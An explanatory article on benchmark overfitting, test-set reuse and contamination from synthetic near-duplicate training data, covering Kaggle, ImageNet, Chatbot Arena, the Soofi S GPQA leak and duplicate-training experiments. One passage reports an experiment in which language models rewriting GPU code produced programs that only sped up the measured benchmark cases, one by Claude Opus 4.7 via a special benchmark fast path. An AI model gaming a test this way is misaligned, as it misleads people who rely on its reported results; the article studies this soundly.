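The same difficulty arises with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where researchers had tuned models for almost a decade without a hidden part to check them. Recht and colleagues had to collect new images. They took 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the collection behind the original, and 10,000 for ImageNet from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Models were up to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new images, but their ranking barely changed.

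Their case against test-set reuse as the cause rests on how the drop varied between models. If years of tuning had produced much of the progress, later models would have gained on the old images and much less on the new ones. The opposite happened. In percentage points, the fitted lines were

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

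Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new test. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% on the old test to 95.5% on the new one, while a method that predates the current generation of neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The best model's lead over the older method therefore grew from 12.8 points to 22.4.

Recht and colleagues also showed that a small change in how they chose images could cause a drop of this size. For ImageNet, paid workers had marked which candidate images belonged to a given category. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on a test set whose images matched the originals in how often workers picked them. It fell by 3.2 points on images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and rose by 2.1 points on the most frequently picked images. All three test sets came from the same pool of photos, and the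 researchers had removed incorrect labels.

A shift in the data is therefore the better explanation, but reusing the test set may still have had some effect. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. A harder test can also spread out the scores of models that were bunched near 100%, which could hide a modest adaptivity gap. When a Kaggle competition splits its data at random, there is no shift in the data, so a constant inflation would have put most submissions below the diagonal. Roelofs and colleagues did not find that.

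### Why the worst case did not happen

Kaggle leaderboards overfit so little partly because each team makes only a small share of a contest's many submissions. On a yes/no test with the insurance contest's 59,657 public items, a team that used 100 submissions for the random-sheet attack would gain only about 1.3 points. Teams share code and ideas, so together they can learn more about the test set than any one team could alone, but they would have to pool their scores deliberately to match the attack.

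Competing models also make many of the same mistakes. The attack relies on answer sheets with unrelated errors, and real submissions are nothing like that. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. If two models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made unrelated mistakes, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share

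μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)

of the images. This averages 62% across the pairs, but the models actually agreed on 85%. When a test set happens to flatter one model, it then tends to flatter the others too, so testing another model gives less of a fresh chance to be lucky.

The proven benefit of similarity between models is modest. For models with 75.6% accuracy, the standard bound allows about 257,000 fixed models on ImageNet's 50,000 images before the risk of an error above one point exceeds 5%. Taking similarity into account allows about four times as many, but that increase barely changes the margin of error. Mania and colleagues reach 100 million models by also assuming that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent. They also extend the theory to adaptive submissions, but there it improves on the usual bound only if all the models an analyst might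 have submitted, under any sequence of scores, resemble a limited set of models.

The large number of possible answers also protects ImageNet, and Feldman and colleagues doubt that a well-intentioned researcher would accidentally carry out an attack as elaborate as theirs. But the number of answers can't be the main explanation for Kaggle. The 40 contests scored by area under the ROC curve, which normally measures performance on yes/no questions, also showed little overfitting.

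The behaviour of analysts may be more important. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, model an analyst as a system whose state of knowledge changes with each new score. If two such states receive the same score, the distance between them shrinks by at least a factor λ, so the influence of old scores fades. With λ below 1, an evaluator can answer t rounds of single questions with an error of the order

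√(K·log t / n), where K = ln(1/(1 − λ)) / ln(1/λ),

leaving out constants and smaller factors. K is about 1 for λ = 0.5, 22 for λ = 0.9 and 458 for λ = 0.99. It does not depend on t, so a forgetful analyst can continue for a long time with the error growing only through the logarithm. The random-sheet attacker has to remember every score until the final vote, which corresponds to λ = 1, where the protection disappears.

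Zrnic and Hardt also analyse the opposite habit, in which first impressions dominate and later scores matter less and less, and this limits overfitting too. Both descriptions seem plausible for contestants who mostly build on their latest or best model, but the theorems assume the strength of the habit rather than measure it. Researchers who ignore every result that doesn't beat the previous best are, in effect, following the Ladder's rule. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't establish how much each contributes.

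### Small tests and unpublished variants

Language model benchmarks lack some of this protection. GSM8K has about 1,000 test problems and HumanEval has 164, far fewer than the 10,000 that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. If fifty model variants each had a true accuracy of 80% and made unrelated errors, the best score among them would average about 83% on a thousand problems and about 87% on 164. A developer can test all fifty in private and publish only the best score, and readers can't tell how much of it is luck.

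A leaderboard for language tasks can keep part of its test data hidden, as Kaggle does. *MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) describes one for ranking documents by relevance to a search query. It scored entries publicly on 5,793 queries, held back 45 others as a check, and limited each group to two submissions a month. On the hidden queries, scored with the same kind of relevance labels, the top public entry had an expected rank of third or fourth out of about forty, depending on the measure. The institution that submitted it had made only two submissions, so it is unlikely to have tuned heavily. However, 45 queries are too few to detect a small gap.

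The best-known dispute about unpublished variants concerns Chatbot Arena, a site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from game results. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. The site has no fixed set of questions to memorise, but each score comes from a finite sample of votes, so a provider who tests several variants can pick the one with the luckiest score.

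*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of providers test many models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and one provider had tested 27 private variants. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted variants to the real site and reported that even identical or nearly identical models could gain an advantage this way. They had a stake in the ranking. On Simon Willison's weblog, they explain that they began asking questions after their own model, Aya Expanse, seemed to be receiving too few votes.

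The site's operators rejected most of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that two scores for the same model, 1069 and 1054, had overlapping confidence intervals. It adds that any provider may submit as many private variants as the site has capacity for, and that large labs submit more because they build more models. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned rebuttal of the simulation, objects that the 100 points depend entirely on the spread of the simulated scores. Its own simulation of 50 identical variants found a negligible effect.

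Both simulations can be right, because they concern different kinds of variants. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. LMArena quotes confidence intervals of roughly 20 to 27 points either way, which imply a standard deviation of 10 to 14 points for identical models. Picking the best of ten identical models would therefore gain about 16 to 21 points by luck. A gain of 100 points needs a standard deviation of about 65, which is plausible only if the variants really differ in how much voters like them. Most of that gain would remain after a fresh round of votes.

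LMArena's operators defend this kind of selection. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes them calling it "a positive thing" if pre-release testing helps developers fit their models to people's preferences. That answers the charge that the scores are mostly luck, but a provider that tests 27 variants still has an advantage over one that tests a single model. The variant that Arena's voters prefer also may not be better at anything else. Under its current policy, LMArena adds a special mark to scores when more than ten models were tested in parallel before release.

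## Do these guarantees cover training on data that resembles the test?

The guarantees against test-set reuse do not cover distribution targeting. They limit the difference between a score on S and accuracy on D, whereas targeting can widen the transfer gap between D and T. A developer can train on a billion tokens of benchmark-like problems, meet every condition of the theorems, and get a score that correctly estimates accuracy on D. The theory does become relevant if the developer uses test scores to decide which synthetic data to make.

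### What the theorems assume about the training data

Thresholdout's guarantee holds whatever data the analyst trains on. The 2015 theorem involves only D, the distribution the held-out items come from, and not T. It allows what Dwork and colleagues call "any additional dataset", which could even be the output of a language model that a developer has told to imitate D.

Suppose a developer generates 100,000 problems in the style of GSM8K without looking at the test, and trains a model on them. The model scores 91% on the synthetic problems and 90% on the held-out ones. With a threshold of four points, Thresholdout will almost certainly return 91% and use none of its budget. It correctly detects no overfitting, because the model would solve about 90% of fresh problems from D, and a perfect reusable holdout would also report 90%.

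In a published case close to this, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (*ToolLoop*, 2026) trained a small model on 11,000 synthetic examples of calling software functions, and it scored 86.40% on a benchmark of such calls. When they left out the functions that also occur in the benchmark, the score was 86.07%, so the overlap explained very little of the original score. They also report good results on a second benchmark, so this is not an example of a gain that failed to transfer.

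The newest theory has the same scope. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) defines success as agreement with "fresh data from the same population".

### What privacy lets through

Differential privacy hides individual items but not what they have in common. Dwork (2011) explains this with a parable about a smoker named Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen even if she had not taken part, so her participation did not cause the harm. Differential privacy protects people only from harm caused by their participation.

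The same applies to a test set. Suppose one in five problems on a thousand-item test involves a percentage discount. Replacing a single problem changes that share by at most 0.1 points, so an evaluator can publish the share with noise of about one point, and the release is 0.1-private. The published share reveals almost nothing about whether a particular problem is in S. But it tells a developer that discounts make up roughly 20% of the test, and the developer can then generate 100,000 discount problems to train on.

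Dwork and colleagues' 2014 paper presents this as a strength of the method, because analysts can learn about the dataset as a whole and therefore about its distribution, which is what scientists want to understand. Distribution targeting depends on the same kind of fact, such as which topics come up, how long the problems are, and what form the answers take.

For most benchmarks, developers can find out whether the new data is helping without using the test, so strict limits on test feedback need not slow targeting down. For instance, a developer can set aside some of GSM8K's training problems and measure progress on those as often as they like.

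### The Kaggle record, read again

By this standard, Kaggle contestants targeted the test distribution as fully as possible, because their training data usually came from the same source as the test and winning required fitting that source closely. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that a contestant could also have used the unlabelled test items to fit the private part of the test, but they assume this had no large effect across many contests.

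The close match between public and private scores is therefore evidence that scores on S still reflect performance on D, even when everyone trains toward D. It doesn't tell us whether that performance transfers to other distributions, and Roelofs and colleagues excluded changes of distribution from their study.

Image recognition offers some evidence about transfer, but only for rankings. Hardt reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the order of models on ImageNet carried over to many other datasets, although their accuracies did not. One of these was ImageNot, a noisy collection from the web designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. But researchers retrained every model from scratch on ImageNot, so the result shows only that network designs that did better on one dataset also did better on the other when all the designs had the same training data. Language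 model users usually take the finished model as it is, so they need to know whether that particular model will do well on their own tasks.

### An invented example with ten problem types

The following numbers are invented. A target domain consists of ten equally common types of problem, and the benchmark covers two of them. A model starts at 50% on every type. Its developer then trains it on synthetic problems of the two benchmark types, with these results:

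| | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two benchmark types | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| Each of the eight other types | 50% | 52% | 2 |
| Accuracy on D | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| Accuracy on T | 50% | 59.6% | 9.6 |

The last row is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 52 = 59.6. The model's score on the target domain has improved by about a quarter as much as its benchmark score, and the transfer gap has grown from zero to 30.4 points.

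Suppose a sceptical evaluator pays the benchmark's authors to write 10,000 new problems and keeps them secret. The model will score about 90% again, with a margin of error of ±0.6 points. This result rules out memorisation and lucky selection as explanations for the score, but it doesn't measure the transfer gap, because the new problems are all of the same two types.

Even knowing a model's exact accuracy on D would leave its accuracy on T largely undetermined. The eight types missing from D make up 80% of T. A model with 90% accuracy on D could have any accuracy on T from 18%, if it fails every problem of those types, to 98%, if it solves them all. Models at these two extremes could give identical answers to every problem in D, so no statistical method could tell them apart from their scores there.

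The only general limit on the transfer gap is the total variation distance between D and T, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of problems. The two benchmark types together have probability 1 under D and 0.2 under T, so the distance is 0.8 and the gap could be as large as 80 points.

To narrow this range, a reader has to assume some link between the two kinds of problem, for example that a model does about equally well on both. That assumption was exactly right before the extra training, but the targeting made it wrong. If scores on the other eight types had also risen to 90%, the assumption would still have held and there would be no transfer gap.

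*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests. It argues that finding no harmful behaviour on a benchmark is uninformative about real use "without a linking assumption". It compares the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 questions from real users. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real questions. These figures don't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks, which may look quite different from ordinary use.

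### When test scores steer the synthetic data

Developers often generate data in rounds. They train a model, find the kinds of problems it does poorly on, and generate more of them. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) describes such a loop for AI agents that use software tools, where each round's results determine what the generator produces next. If those results come from separate development problems, S remains independent of the model. If they come from the test set, the developer is both targeting the test distribution and reusing the test set, and the theory bounds the effect of the reuse.

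The simplest limit is the description-length bound, which counts bits of feedback. Suppose the developer receives b bits of information from S in total, and that everything else, including the generator and its prompts, is independent of S. There are at most 2^b possible feedback histories, and each leads to one synthetic dataset and one final model. By the counting argument used for the Ladder, the fixed-model bound then applies with k = 2^b, which gives

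τ = √((b·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

For a thousand problems and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 points with no feedback, about 9 points with 20 bits of feedback, and 19 points with 100 bits. With ten thousand problems, the margins for 20 and 100 bits fall to 3 and 6 points.

Learning which of two data mixtures scored higher uses one bit. An exact score on a thousand problems has 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits, so 100 bits corresponds to ten exact scores. Detailed results use up the allowance much faster. If the test has ten topics with 100 problems each, reporting all ten topic scores once uses about 67 bits and raises the margin to nearly 16 points. Topic scores are also the most useful kind of report for deciding what to generate next.

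The formula doesn't include the amount of synthetic data or the developer's intentions. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of essentially the same bound for automated searches. It also reports an experiment with detailed feedback and a very small test, in which three language models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics processors to make them faster and received timings on a few fixed configurations. In Gallego's worked example, ten rounds on three configurations reveal up to 1,920 bits, and the bound is about 15 times the range of possible scores.

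Of the 53 programs that became faster on the measured configurations, 16 showed no real gain on an unseen one or gave wrong results there. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one of the 16, which had a special fast path for the benchmark case. It ran 8.1 times as fast as the original in that case and 10% slower in the unseen one. Nobody had asked the models to exploit the benchmark. The unseen configurations often differed in kind from the measured ones, so these failures reflect the transfer gap as well as reuse. Two of the 16 were harmless, because the hardware left no room for improvement on the unseen configuration.

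Allouah and Duchi prove that when feedback covers several separate criteria, the number of test items needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √k for k submissions. They also tested an attack on saved results from four language model benchmarks. Their entries sent each question to one of two existing models at random, and a final entry combined the most promising ones by majority vote. When the leaderboard released task-by-task results, this final entry came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones in 95% of trials on average. The figure was 49% when the leaderboard released only new records in the overall score. Even the detailed leaderboard withheld results for any entry that an earlier one had clearly beaten. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

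Limiting such feedback would not have changed much in the ten-type example. If the developer had used 20 bits of test feedback to choose the synthetic data, the bound would limit how far the score could exceed 90%, but the 30.4-point gap between D and T would remain.

### Seeding the generator with test items

Developers commonly show a generator some example problems and ask for similar ones. If the examples come from GSM8K's training problems, they reveal a lot about D but nothing further about S, so b is zero. If they come from the test set, b has to include their text. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) counts English at about one bit per character, so a 200-character problem adds about 200 bits. On a thousand-item test, about fifteen such problems push the bound past 100 points, beyond which it guarantees nothing.

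When the developer seeds the generator with only a few test problems, a simpler argument gives a much tighter limit on the inflation. If the developer picks fifteen test problems at random and never uses the other 985, those 985 are still a fresh sample. The fifteen can add at most 1.5 points to the score, and an evaluator who knows which they are can leave them out. If the developer uses all thousand as seeds, no fresh sample remains, and neither argument limits the inflation. The model may still have learned to solve problems from all of D, but its score on S no longer shows that. Searching the training data for exact copies of the test problems might find nothing, because the generator has reworded them.

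A developer who never opens the test file can still have this problem if the generator has already seen the test. Arora and Zhang's use of the bound shows how strict the independence condition is. They count the bits needed to explain a model's training to an imaginary expert who knows everything discovered before the test set was created and nothing discovered since. They exclude later discoveries because researchers may have adopted newer methods because they did well on the test. For ResNet-152, an image recognition model with a 4.49% error rate on ImageNet, Arora and Zhang needed 426 bits, which limits its error on the whole distribution to 7.39%.

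A current language model used as a generator would fail the expert's condition. At least one recent base model can write out most of GSM8K's test set. If a developer asks such a model for new school mathematics problems, some of the results may be semantic duplicates of test problems. The true value of b is then unknown, even if the developer has never looked at a test score.

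## What happens when models train on synthetic data close to the test?

Training on data that resembles a benchmark can raise a model's accuracy by 20 points on test items it has never seen. Most of the controlled evidence comes from two 2026 studies. In some of their experiments the model improved only on the benchmark, in one the gain carried over to a related test, and in a few there was no gain.

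### How developers make the data

Most pipelines for synthetic data start from seeds, which may be documents, topics or existing questions, and have a language model turn them into new items. Other models try to solve the items, and the developer discards those that turn out to be broken, trivial or too close to a test. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, document such a pipeline for terminal tasks, in which an AI agent works at a computer's command line to repair a program, for example, or analyse a set of files. It runs almost entirely on AI agents:

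1. A planning agent looks at the tasks made so far and picks areas of professional work that they don't yet cover. A research agent reads documentation, code repositories and bug reports from one such area and writes a seed, which is a draft instruction with the evidence behind it.
2. A construction agent turns the seed into a task with five parts: the instruction, a working environment, a reference solution, a private program that checks the result, and the settings for running it.
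3. An agent that took no part in the construction attempts the task, with access only to the instruction and the environment. The attempt may reveal that the task leaks its answer, has unfair scoring or leaves too little to do. If the environment already contains the function the agent should write, for instance, the construction agent removes it and the trial starts again.
4. Another agent extends the accepted tasks with further requirements that build on earlier results.
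5. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempts each of the 1,535 finished tasks twice. After filtering, 2,852 of the 3,070 recorded attempts remain as training data.

Zou and colleagues also decontaminated the data before training, removing whatever overlapped with the benchmarks they planned to use. But the data still resembles Terminal-Bench, a leading benchmark for this kind of work, in ways that an overlap check doesn't remove. The tasks follow Terminal-Bench's five-part format, and the teacher worked in Terminus2, the command-line software the researchers later used to test their model on Terminal-Bench.

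After training on these records, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B improved from 41.6% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It also improved from 5.5% to 17.2% on AutomationBench, which tests business automation, and from 20.5% to 31.8% on VitaBench, which tests customer service and similar tasks. Familiarity with one benchmark's format can't explain all of these gains. The model was also imitating a capable teacher over long stretches of work, which might help on any task of this kind. Separating the two effects would require training a second model on equally long records of unrelated work. The gains in mathematics were small; the largest was 6.6 points on the AIME 2025 competition, or two problems out of 30.

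Some pipelines generate new questions from existing ones, which brings the data closer to a particular dataset. In *Autodata* (2026), the agents that write questions receive samples so that the new ones match "the expected difficulty and format". Each new question must ask exactly one thing and have a one-sentence answer. The instructions advise against bare whole numbers as answers because a model could guess them. If a developer takes the samples from a benchmark's training questions, this method produces near-distribution synthetic data by design.

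### From exact copies to shared topics

Training items can resemble a test item to different degrees. For the earlier GSM8K-style problem about a baker's takings, the range looks like this:

| Relation to the test item | Example of a training item |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The baker problem, word for word |
| Paraphrase | "Loaves cost $3. A baker sells 14 before noon and half that number after. What are the day's takings?" |
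| Semantic duplicate | A florist sells 20 roses on Saturday and half as many on Sunday, at four dollars each |
| Same template | Another short story problem with a few steps, such as how much flour is left after five days of baking |
| Same topic | A lesson on multiplying prices by quantities |

The label depends on which test item a problem is compared with. The florist problem is a semantic duplicate of the baker problem, but compared with nearly all the other problems in GSM8K, it is only another item built on the same template.

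The training data of leading models still contains exact copies of test material. SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark built from real bugs in open-source software that many AI developers also train on. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026), every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Models that had seen a task were also more likely to pass it, partly because some checks depend on details that the problem statement omits.

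The terminal tasks fall between shared template and shared topic, because they use Terminal-Bench's format but take their subjects from elsewhere. A case that came to light in July 2026 involved paraphrases.

### Reworded GPQA questions in an open model

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, disclose a case of distribution targeting that turned into contamination. In a late phase of training Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters built for a publicly funded German consortium, they included reworded training questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. They did this openly, and they point to similar data in the models Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. The reworded questions came to 3.3 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the data pool for that phase.

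Shortly after the release, outside users found that the dataset also contained reworded test questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. These included GPQA Diamond, its most widely reported part. GPQA has no training questions, but the hosting site Hugging Face labels its single file group "train" by default, and the Soofi team's software chose data by that label. The same mistake let in three other test sets. The team had not used those for evaluation, but the first version of the report had included GPQA among its held-out benchmarks.

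While the model trained on this data, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 22 correct answers out of 198. Nothing in the team's monitoring looked suspicious, because the rise was gradual and accuracy on the programming benchmark HumanEval rose even more over the same period, by 18.3 points. Droste and colleagues describe the effect as slow inflation that looks just like a real improvement. How much of the 11-point rise was inflation is unknown, because measuring it would require a second training run without the leaked questions. Some of the rise may reflect better knowledge of science, since accuracy on MMLU-STEM, a broader collection of science and mathematics questions, rose by 9 points.

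The team withdrew its GPQA scores and published a corrected dataset. It now checks each source against a list of approved training sets, which addresses the actual mistake. It also screens its final training data for word sequences that appear in the tests, but that screen alone might well have missed many of these questions, because a model had reworded them and translated some into German.

### Why overlap filters miss semantic duplicates

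Developers usually search training data for test items by matching text. A 13-gram filter, for example, discards a training document that shares 13 consecutive words with a test item. The florist problem shares no such sequence with the baker problem, so it passes. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the methods that developers disclosed for nine models or model families, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method described in any detail compared text. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a filter based on meaning, and it gave no details.

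To find out how much gets through, they searched Olmo 3's training data, which its developers publish in full. They used all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the earlier, much larger stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so they could find the texts closest to each test item. A language model then judged whether the closest texts were duplicates, and a stronger model checked the pairs it had flagged.

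The data contained at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks for beginners, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a competitive programming site.

Counting items with "at least one" duplicate makes the result sensitive to the judge's errors. Spiesberger and colleagues checked its work by hand and found that it had wrongly accepted about 5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs. With 100 candidates per test item, that error rate alone would give over 99% of items at least one false duplicate (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994). The second check should have removed many of these errors. More importantly, the researchers classed about 40% of the sampled MBPP matches as duplicates, far more than a 5% error rate could produce. The judge also missed some real duplicates, and the search covered only a small part of the early training data, so the true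 numbers could be higher.

The finding about MBPP is less surprising given how simple its tasks are. One asks for a function that returns the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a few lines of code in another programming language. Another asks for the even numbers in a list. A large collection of code will contain solutions to tasks like these, whether or not anyone had MBPP in mind.

In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the duplicate looks different from the test item, but the same algorithm solves both. For instance, one MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. A student who learned the method from one problem and recognised that it solves the other would have learned something useful, so "contamination" fits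 these pairs less well than it fits paraphrases.

Spiesberger and colleagues then applied published filters to the confirmed duplicates:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 50-character strings (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Matching 13-grams (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Full Olmo 3 procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Full Claude Opus 4.5 procedure | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
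| All tested filters together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The filters would probably remove a larger share of duplicates from raw data, because the Olmo team had already filtered this corpus once, which would have removed some of the easiest cases. That first filtering also missed some duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues found that one of the later training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

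Embeddings can narrow the search but are a poor filter on their own. Between 60% and 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, and almost none below about 0.35 were. Any cut-off between those values either discards many harmless texts or lets many duplicates through. Small classifiers trained on the judge's decisions did better, agreeing with it on 95% to 97% of a validation set. But a developer who used one to remove every duplicate of an MBPP task would also remove a lot of ordinary beginner programming.

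### Training on half a benchmark

Finding duplicates in the training data doesn't show that they raised the score. To test whether duplicates have this effect, Spiesberger and colleagues randomly split a benchmark's items in half. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the "seen" items, and tested it on the original items from both halves. They also tested it on a control benchmark, meant to measure a similar ability with differently built items.

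The clearest result came from MuSR, a set of 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each. Each story comes from a logic tree that lists the evidence about means, motive and opportunity. This let Spiesberger and colleagues make duplicates at three distances from the original. They wrote a new story from the same tree, changed one branch that doesn't affect the answer, or changed all such branches. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a worked solution to each mystery for Olmo to learn from.

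Before this training, Olmo solved 66% of the mysteries. Afterwards it solved 85.7% to 87.5% of the seen ones and 86.0% to 87.9% of the unseen ones, depending on the type of duplicate. Training on exact copies gave almost the same results, 87.9% for seen mysteries and 87.3% for unseen ones.

The training data contained a semantic duplicate of each seen item, but for unseen items it contained only other mysteries built on the same template. If having a duplicate of a particular mystery had helped with that mystery, the model should have done better on the seen half, but the results for the two halves were similar. The model seems to have learned how to solve this kind of mystery in general, which is what a developer doing distribution targeting would want. In the notation used earlier, accuracy on D rose by about 20 points, and the score on S remained a fair estimate of that accuracy.

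Olmo may largely have learned its teacher's method. When it trained on solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, which solves 91.6% of the mysteries, it scored slightly below that. When the solutions came from GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker teacher that solves 84%, Olmo reached only 81% to 83%.

Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo on the texts in its corpus that were most similar to the mysteries without being duplicates. Accuracy barely changed, at 65% to 69%, and they conclude that topical similarity alone doesn't produce the gain. The comparison is weak for MuSR, though, because the corpus contained nothing much like a MuSR mystery. It shows that loosely related text doesn't help, but it doesn't separate the effect of duplicates from that of the template. Comparing the seen and unseen halves does that better.

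It is less clear whether the new skill transfers. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, a collection of longer and much harder detective puzzles. After training on semantic duplicates, Olmo's accuracy on TrueDetective stayed between 28% and 30%, while random guessing would give about 24%. Because Olmo can hardly solve these puzzles at all, it might improve considerably at reasoning about evidence without its score changing. Spiesberger and colleagues call the flat result only weak evidence against transfer.

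Two other benchmarks gave different results. On ZebraLogic, training on paraphrased puzzles barely changed accuracy on the unseen half, which went from 36.9% to 36.2%. When the researchers also shuffled the training puzzles and moved them to new subjects, accuracy fell to 28.4%. They suggest tentatively that the combined changes took the puzzles and their worked solutions too far from the original test. Training on similar but much easier puzzles from the corpus lowered accuracy the most, to 22.9%, so even data with the right general form can lower a score if its difficulty is wrong. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo had already trained on exact copies of about half the test.

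On MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy from 46.4% to 55.1% on the seen half and to 53.6% on the unseen half. Accuracy on the control, HumanEval, rose even more, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The duplicates were reworded tasks with several alternative Python solutions, each with explanatory comments, so they might well have taught general programming. Training on exact copies instead raised accuracy to 63.0% on the seen half but only to 48.8% on the unseen half, and HumanEval accuracy fell to 49.2%.

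### A smaller dose of duplicates

The model in these experiments trained almost entirely on duplicates. Real training data contains far fewer, so Spiesberger and colleagues repeated the MuSR experiment with a mixture. They estimated from their search of the Olmo data that about four in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP item. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of the 125 seen mysteries, four for each. A second version contained exact copies instead, and a clean version contained neither. They trained three base models on each version for ten passes through the data.

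The table gives accuracy on the unseen half, with accuracy on the seen half in brackets:

| Base model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% (52.5%) | 62.4% (69.4%) | 51.2% (75.5%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% (60.4%) | 68.9% (73.6%) | 65.6% (99.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% (62.3%) | 74.7% (77.6%) | 75.0% (100.0%) |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points compared with training on clean data, a statistically significant difference for all three models. For the two Qwen models, this gain was about as large as the gain from exact copies. Semantic duplicates would also be much harder for an auditor to detect by comparing accuracy on the seen and unseen halves. Models trained on exact copies did 24 to 34 points better on the seen half, while those trained on semantic duplicates did only 3 to 7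 points better.

The Olmo result is less certain than the others. After five passes through the data, the two models did not differ on the unseen half, and part of the later difference arose because the clean-data model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The experiment's duplication was only partly realistic. The rate of four in 10,000 applies to each item, but duplicating 125 items at once made duplicates 5% of the whole mixture. In the Soofi S data, reworded questions from all 25 benchmarks together made up about 0.05%, a hundredth of that share, though they amounted to far more text. The rate also comes from MBPP, because the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data. The experiment makes it plausible that duplicates already in training data inflate some scores, but it doesn't establish how much they inflated any published score.

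### The Inflation Score and Factory-GSM

Thankaraj and colleagues approached the problem from the developer's side. They deliberately trained models of different sizes on synthetic data close to a benchmark, trained others directly on the test set, and compared the two. Their measure, the Inflation Score, is the increase in the gap between benchmark accuracy and held-out accuracy that results from adding the extra data. In its simplest form this is

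Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀),

where B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on a held-out set that tests the same capability. The subscript 1 marks the model with the additional data and 0 the model without it.

Suppose a model scores 60% on the benchmark and 55% on the held-out set when trained without the extra data, and 85% and 62% when trained with it. The gap grows from 5 points to 23, so the Inflation Score is 18. If the scores with the extra data were instead 85% and 80%, the Inflation Score would be zero, because the improvement would have carried over in full. The score subtracts the original gap because one set may be easier than the other, as the rebuilt image benchmarks showed.

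Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on benchmark-like synthetic data can raise the Inflation Score as much as training on the test set itself. The two kinds of training may still affect the model differently. The gap between the benchmark and the held-out set can grow because the model memorised answers or because it got better at the benchmark's type of question, and the Inflation Score doesn't distinguish between the two. Testing the model on new items from the benchmark's own source would help to tell them apart.

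To see what the models had learned, Thankaraj and colleagues tested them on Factory-GSM, the GSM8K problems with new surface stories mentioned earlier. A model that had learned to work out which quantities to add and multiply should find the new version about as easy as the old one. Accuracy dropped, which Thankaraj and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models had learned shortcuts specific to the benchmark. But unfamiliar words or longer sentences can also make a rewritten test harder for every model, so the drop needs to be compared with that of models that never trained on the extra data. If those models lose much less accuracy, the difference must come from the training.

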